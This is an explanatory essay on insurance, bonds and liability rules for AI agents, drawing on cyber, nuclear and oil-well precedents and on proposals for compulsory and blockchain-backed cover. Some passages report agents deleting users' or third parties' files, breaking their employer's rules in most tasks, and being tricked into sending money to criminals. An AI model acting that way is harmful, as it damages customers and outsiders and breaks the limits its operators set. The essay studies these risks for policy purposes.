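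Cyber insurance is a closer and less encouraging comparison. Insurers kept their data to themselves and relied on questionnaires that customers often answered wrongly. When premiums were low, insurers competed for business and did not insist on simple precautions such as a second login step. A wave of ransomware attacks, in which criminals lock a victim's files and demand payment, then caused heavy losses in 2020 and 2021.

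More recently, some cyber insurers have continuously scanned customers' systems and warned them about weaknesses. In 2019, the share of premiums paid out in claims was 53 percentage points lower for the most successful quarter of insurers than for the least successful quarter. The gap widened to 74 points in 2020, when attacks surged. Trout and colleagues take this as a sign that good supervision works, though it could also mean that the more successful insurers chose safer customers. Trout and colleagues acknowledge that scholars are generally sceptical that cyber insurance has improved security.

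After an attack, a company with cyber insurance calls a hotline, and the insurer sends a lawyer, who brings in the technical investigators. The lawyer's job is to limit what the company has to pay, and a frank report on the company's failures could help a plaintiff prove negligence. Trout and colleagues cite evidence that companies and insurers therefore suppressed findings that could have prevented the next attack.

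The same thing could easily happen with agents, because an insurer can reduce its claims either by preventing accidents or by making it harder for victims to win. The second method lowers q and weakens deterrence. For example, an insurer that paid for OpenAI's defence would have had little reason to want the company to publish its agents' transcripts. Reporting duties can limit this by making companies disclose incidents whatever their insurers prefer.

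Agents' mistakes may be easier to insure than cyber attacks in one respect. Insurance can encourage criminals, because they know that an insured company is more likely to pay a ransom. That incentive doesn't exist when an agent deletes the wrong database by mistake.

### Does an exclusion deter deployment?

If an insurer excludes AI from a policy, the company bears the loss itself. A company with enough money to cover the loss should then be more careful than it was under a flat premium. Suppose the retailer has only $100,000. The exclusion puts that money at risk, which gives the retailer some reason to take more care. But if its agent still wipes the clinic's records, the clinic can collect at most $100,000 of its $300,000 loss, whereas insurance could have covered all of it.

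The retailer must also know about the exclusion before it deploys the agent, or the exclusion cannot deter it. Lucas writes that most businesses have not checked whether they have cover for AI. Fenwick warns that insurers sometimes narrow a policy through its definitions, without adding an obvious exclusion, so a company may discover the gap only when it makes a claim.

Exclusions can stop an activity when a lender or customer requires insurance for it. After the September 2001 attacks, insurers withdrew cover for terrorism, and some large building projects stopped because their lenders required that cover. Companies could likewise have to hold back AI agents if, for example, a bank refused to buy software from suppliers without AI cover. The insurance broker Gallagher already advises companies that dealing with the exclusions early can help them stay competitive when they bid for work. Governments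 could require all deployers to have insurance, but so far most need it only if a customer or lender asks.

There is little evidence yet that exclusions have slowed the use of agents. Trout and colleagues cite surveys in which about 60% of business leaders said they had slowed their adoption of AI for fear of errors, and over 90% wanted insurance designed for AI. But these leaders feared errors, not specifically gaps in their insurance, and survey answers are a poor guide to what people buy. Business spending on the most advanced AI grew by more than 300% in 2025, but that was before the Verisk forms existed. A better test will come when companies that have lost their cover at renewal decide whether to keep using agents.

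## Should companies have to carry insurance or set money aside before deploying agents?

A company can usually deploy an agent without insurance, even if it could never pay for the harm the agent might do. A government could require the company to prove in advance that it can pay, either by buying insurance or by setting aside its own money. The company could then no longer avoid the cost of an accident by having too few assets to pay for it.

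The company in the earlier example has $50m and an agent with a 3% chance of causing $1bn of harm. It refuses a $2m safeguard that would cut the chance to 2%, because the safeguard saves it only $0.5m. If the law makes the company insure the whole $1bn, a fair premium, one that just covers expected claims, is $30m without the safeguard and $20m with it. The safeguard now cuts the premium by $10m, so the company buys it. If the deployment would earn only $5m, the company drops it, which is also better for society.

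This works only if the insurer can tell whether the company has adopted the safeguard. If it charges $30m with or without it, the company has less reason to be careful than it did uninsured, when its own $50m was at risk. Compulsory insurance could therefore make each agent more dangerous, though there would be fewer agents because the premium would still rule out deployments that earn too little to cover it. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, expects insurers to be able to deter at least these low-earning deployments, since they can base premiums on easily checked facts such as a company's size and industry. Trout's employer sells AI insurance but did not fund the article.

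Compulsory insurance also does little for victims who cannot prove their claims, because a premium reflects only the claims an insurer expects to pay. The insurance raises D, the amount a company can pay, but leaves q, the chance that somebody makes the company pay, mostly unchanged.

A company that posts a bond sets aside its own money and loses it if its agent does harm, so it has a reason to be careful even if nobody is watching. But bonds are expensive for rare disasters. If a company could earn 8% a year on its money elsewhere, a $1bn bond would cost it $80m a year, compared with a $20m insurance premium. Bonds are therefore better suited to smaller or more predictable harms.

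### What cars, reactors and oil wells show

Governments already require proof of funds for many risky activities, in very different amounts.

| Activity | What the law requires |
|---|---|
| Driving in California | Insurance of $30,000 for one person's injuries and $60,000 for one accident |
| Testing driverless cars in California | $5m in insurance, a bond or proof of the company's own funds |
| Running a large American nuclear reactor | $500m of insurance per site, plus up to about $158m per reactor towards an accident anywhere in the country |
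| Mining coal in the United States | A bond for the cost of restoring the land, at least $10,000 |
| Drilling for oil or gas on American federal land | A bond of at least $150,000 per lease, under a 2024 rule |

Massachusetts introduced compulsory motor insurance in 1927, and every other state except New Hampshire eventually followed, according to CSIS's *The Insurance Industry's Retreat from AI Threatens to Slow Innovation and Adoption* (2026). Car insurers later paid for crash tests that influenced how manufacturers design cars. But *The Effect of Automobile Insurance and Accident Liability Laws on Traffic Fatalities* (Cohen and Dehejia, 2004) compared American states between 1970 and 1998 and found that wider insurance led to more road deaths. This looks like moral hazard, since insurers in those years could not observe how carefully each customer drove. An insurer that assessed an AI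 agent only through an annual questionnaire would have the same problem.

The nuclear scheme has given its insurer much better information. Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act in 1957, after private insurers declined to cover nuclear power on their own. American Nuclear Insurers covers the first $500m of damage. Trout says it employs nuclear engineers, regularly inspects plants and adjusts each plant's premium based on what it finds. If damage exceeds $500m, every operator in the country must contribute. Trout and colleagues put this second layer at about $13bn, and a 2023 adjustment for inflation raised it to about $15bn. Beyond that, the operators owe nothing, and the act leaves Congress to decide how to compensate the remaining victims.

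The pooled layer gives operators a reason to care about one another's safety, because a company with two reactors could owe about $316m for an accident at a rival's plant. But a careless operator contributes no more per reactor to this layer than a careful one, so the scheme relies on inspections and pressure from other operators to prevent moral hazard. A federal agency also licenses and inspects the plants, so their safety record can't be credited to insurance alone.

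CSIS argues that the nuclear insurance model would need major changes to work for AI. A nuclear accident happens at a known site, but a defect in a shared AI system has no single location. The developer, the cloud provider and each deployer might all be partly responsible. These differences would make it much harder to decide whether an insured event had happened and whose policy should pay first.

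Mining and drilling bonds show how a requirement can fail when the amount is too low. In 2019 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies, found that bonds on federal land averaged $2,122 per well, but cleaning up a well cost between $20,000 and $145,000. The minimum bond for a lease had been $10,000 since 1960. An operator with a bond that small may save money by abandoning its wells. Setting the amount would be harder for AI agents, because nobody can predict what damage an agent might do, whereas an engineer can estimate the cost of plugging a well.

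### Designs for AI

Trout compares two possible insurance laws. The first would require many developers and deployers to carry about $100m of cover for a wide range of harms. It would let insurers exclude catastrophes and would accept cover from any insurer, including a captive insurer that the company itself owns. Trout expects this law to achieve little, because a captive is unlikely to challenge its owner's decisions and the limit is too low to affect precautions against larger disasters. In the example above, $100m of cover would make the safeguard worth only $1m to the company, which would not buy the safeguard unless the limit exceeded $200m.

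The second law would apply only to the few developers with the most advanced models. They would need at least $2bn of cover for specified catastrophes, such as the failure of critical infrastructure, from a financially strong insurer that they did not own outright. This design is better for preventing disasters, but it would not help the dental clinic whose records the retailer's agent deleted. A modest requirement for ordinary deployers could get the clinic's whole $300,000 claim paid, even if it did little to make agents safer. A government could adopt both requirements, with different amounts.

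Trout prefers the insurer under the second law to be a mutual, a company owned by its policyholders. Frontier developers would insure one another against catastrophes, inspect one another's work and share the cost of safety research. They could also lend the mutual some of their engineers, who would understand the risks better than an ordinary insurer's staff. If the developers refused to cooperate, the government could require existing insurers to cover them jointly, probably at a higher price.

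The usual precedent for a mutual insurer is Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which American nuclear operators own. Trout and colleagues say it has played an important part in the industry's self-regulation. But it mainly covers damage to its members' own plants and their losses while a plant is shut. An AI mutual would cover harm to other people, so its members might be less strict with one another.

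Under negligence law, courts often judge a company's care by comparing it with the rest of its industry. A mutual insurer that covered every leading developer could therefore reduce its claims by keeping industry standards low. Trout thinks compulsory insurance would work better with strict liability, because the mutual could then reduce its claims only by preventing harm or defeating valid claims.

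Catastrophe bonds would bring in money from outside the insurance industry. Investors might pay $500m into a fund and receive interest. If a specified disaster happened, the money would go towards claims, and otherwise the investors would get it back when the bond ended. Because the money is there from the start, the cover is reliable but expensive. Trout and colleagues report that such bonds supply only about 0.5% of cyber cover. Some people hope to learn from the bonds' prices how likely investors think an AI catastrophe is. But investors know far less than developers do, so somebody would still have to test the models and assess the risk before a bond was issued.

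Only a government could pay for the very largest disasters. CSIS proposes a layered scheme like the nuclear one, in which private insurance pays first, then the AI industry, then the government. It mentions about $500m for the first layer and tens of billions for the second. These amounts seem to be copied from the nuclear scheme rather than based on estimates of what an AI disaster would cost. CSIS suggests that Congress prepare the scheme but wait for better data on incidents before setting the terms.

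The law would also have to define the disasters that trigger government payment. The 2017 NotPetya cyberattack led to a $1.4bn dispute between the drug company Merck and its insurers over whether the attack counted as an act of war. They settled in January 2024, the day before New Jersey's Supreme Court was due to hear the case. A definition of an AI catastrophe could produce similar disputes, particularly if thousands of small failures had to count as one event.

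### Has any government adopted a requirement?

No government appears to have made insurance a general condition of deploying AI agents. The closest proposal may be the European Parliament's resolution of October 2020, which called for compulsory liability insurance for operators of high-risk AI systems. The proposal would have capped their liability at €2m for death or injury and €1m for property damage and some financial losses. The resolution could not create law by itself. The European Commission's later draft AI Liability Directive, since abandoned, only provided for a review of whether compulsory insurance was needed.

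American politicians have concentrated on who should be liable. In October 2026, *Trump's AI Liability Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) described the Trump administration as embracing legal liability as a way to enforce AI safety. The same month, *Democrat rolls out AI liability proposal* (Wu, 2026) reported that Lori Trahan's CLAIM Act would make it easier for third parties to sue developers. Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill on liability for hacking by agents, according to *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say* (Graham, 2026). Bills like these could raise q, but a victim who wins in court will collect nothing if the company has no money.

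In March 2026 four Chinese government bodies issued guidelines that call for specialised AI insurance and reserves to support it. CSIS describes the guidelines as a way to speed up AI adoption by taking some of the risk off companies. If premiums do not rise with the risk, the policy could make Chinese deployers less careful, though it would also help compensate their victims.

### Deposits that pay automatically

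A provider, meaning the company that runs an agent, could also set money aside voluntarily to reassure its customers. The signed logs that Hua and colleagues propose are part of a larger system called verifiable agent insurance, which works in five steps:

1. The provider promises that its agent will follow a rule that a computer can check, such as emailing only people on an approved list. It also fixes the payout for breaking the promise, for example 0.1 ether (a cryptocurrency).
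2. It deposits enough for at least one payout with a program on a blockchain, a public record that nobody can secretly change. After that, the provider cannot alter the promise.
3. Recording software sends the customer a signed fingerprint of the log after each action. It also announces each action in advance, so the provider cannot carry one out and leave it off the record.
4. A customer who believes the agent broke the promise files a claim and puts down a small deposit, which discourages false claims. The provider has three days to send the full log to an independent verifier.
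5. If the log shows a violation, or if it is missing or altered, the customer receives the payout and gets the deposit back. Otherwise the provider keeps the customer's deposit.

Overall, the system caught violations in 63.6% of the runs that contained any, or 79.8% with better records, and raised false alarms in about 7% of the rest. The detection rate varied widely by type of violation. The system caught more than 90% of successful attacks that tricked an agent into doing something like sending money to a criminal, but fewer than 20% of the runs in which customer-service agents broke their employer's rules. Better records raised that last figure to about 60%.

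One of the customer-service agents broke at least one rule in 123 of its 164 tasks. A provider that had promised 0.1 ether per violation and deposited 1 ether would have used up its deposit after ten successful claims. That would give the provider a strong reason to improve the agent, but a voluntary system also lets it promise less. A regulator could prevent this by requiring a minimum set of promises and a minimum deposit.

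The system resembles a bond more than ordinary insurance, because the provider pays claims with its own money. This avoids moral hazard, but customers can collect no more than the deposit holds, and the payout does not depend on how much they lost. A dishonest provider could also provoke its own agent into breaking a promise and claim the money back before real customers did, but anyone could see that the deposit was gone, which would damage the provider's reputation.

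The system cannot detect some violations. In July 2026 an agent running OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol misread the location of a folder and ran a command that deleted files in its user's home directory. A promise could require the user to approve that exact command, but the log could not show which files the command would delete.

The system's most serious limit is that only a customer registered for the session can file a claim. The dental clinic was not using the retailer's agent, so it would receive nothing. Verifiable agent insurance could make providers more careful with their customers' data, but outsiders could not collect money or see the log.

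### Would anyone sell the insurance?

If a law required companies to carry insurance that nobody would sell, it would in effect ban them from deploying agents. In 2012 the United States and its European allies cut off insurance for most of the world's tankers if they carried Iranian oil. Nearly all major oil ports require that insurance, so Iran's exports fell sharply. AI developers might also be unable to buy the insurance they need. Specialised AI policies cover at most about $50m, and CSIS reports that even OpenAI has total cover of only up to roughly $300m.

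Trout asked insurers what they might offer. A few might sell a developer up to a few hundred million dollars of catastrophe cover at a yearly price of about 6% to 10% of the limit, or $12m to $20m for $200m of cover. If the yearly chance of a full $200m payout were 2%, a fair premium would be only $4m, so most of the price would reflect the insurers' uncertainty. Trout expects ordinary insurers to refuse cover above about $500m. A government could start with a lower requirement and raise it as developers built up a mutual insurer.

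Insurers have coped with some new risks better than their caution suggests. The NotPetya cyberattack of 2017 led to about $3bn in insured losses, yet cyber insurers paid claims equal to only 32.4% of their premiums that year. Insurers did much worse with disasters they had not considered, such as the September 2001 attacks and the long Covid lockdowns. An agent could well cause a disaster that insurers have not considered, but a government agency might not foresee it either.

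The legal scholars Kenneth Abraham and Catherine Sharkey are more optimistic, according to CSIS. They think fears about insuring AI will prove exaggerated or unwarranted, because existing policies already cover some claims and a specialised market will follow. If they are right, companies could meet an insurance requirement more easily. The requirement would still be needed, because companies with little to lose have the weakest reason to buy insurance voluntarily.

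Independent checks would help insurers see a company's safeguards. In June 2026 Connecticut passed a law allowing the state to license up to five organisations to verify AI systems, in a pilot starting in July 2027. Participation is voluntary, and a company that passes can use the result as evidence if somebody sues it. An insurer could also offer that company a lower premium, provided the verifier checks often enough to notice when a safeguard has been switched off.

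### Small companies and liability caps

Compulsory insurance could keep small companies out of the market. A large developer can afford a $20m premium and a team to deal with inspectors, while a start-up can't. Trout would exempt smaller developers or make the required amount grow with their activity. But an exemption would lift the requirement from the companies least able to pay their victims.

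A better rule might base the amount on what the agent can do. An agent that can only read public web pages would need no insurance, while one that can delete files or move money would need some. Suppose the retailer's storage agent has a one in 1,000 chance each year of doing $300,000 of damage to somebody like the clinic. The fair premium would be $300 a year, and a small business could probably afford that even if the insurer's costs tripled it. If a company can't afford a fair premium for a riskier agent, deploying that agent may not be worth the danger to other people.

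Insurers and investors may ask for a cap on liability in return for accepting compulsory insurance. Nuclear operators got such a cap, and the Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2008 that it was worth about $600,000 a year to each reactor. The cap is a subsidy because the public bears the risk of losses above it.

Whether a cap on liability would weaken deterrence for AI depends on the developer's wealth. Suppose a developer has a 0.01% chance each year of causing a $100bn catastrophe, an expected harm of $10m a year. If it has only $5bn, it expects to pay $0.5m. A law that made it insure $15bn and capped its liability there would raise its expected payment to $1.5m, giving it more reason to take care. For a developer rich enough to pay the whole $100bn, the same law would cut it from $10m to $1.5m.

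Trout replies that a high enough cap does little harm, because beyond some point larger possible losses probably don't lead to more safety work. That may be true of efforts to prevent a disaster, but it is less convincing for precautions that limit the damage once one has begun. A government that sets a cap could charge developers for the risk it takes over, which in this example would be $8.5m a year. A government could instead require insurance without capping liability. American motor insurance generally works this way, so a driver who causes more harm than the policy covers still owes the rest.
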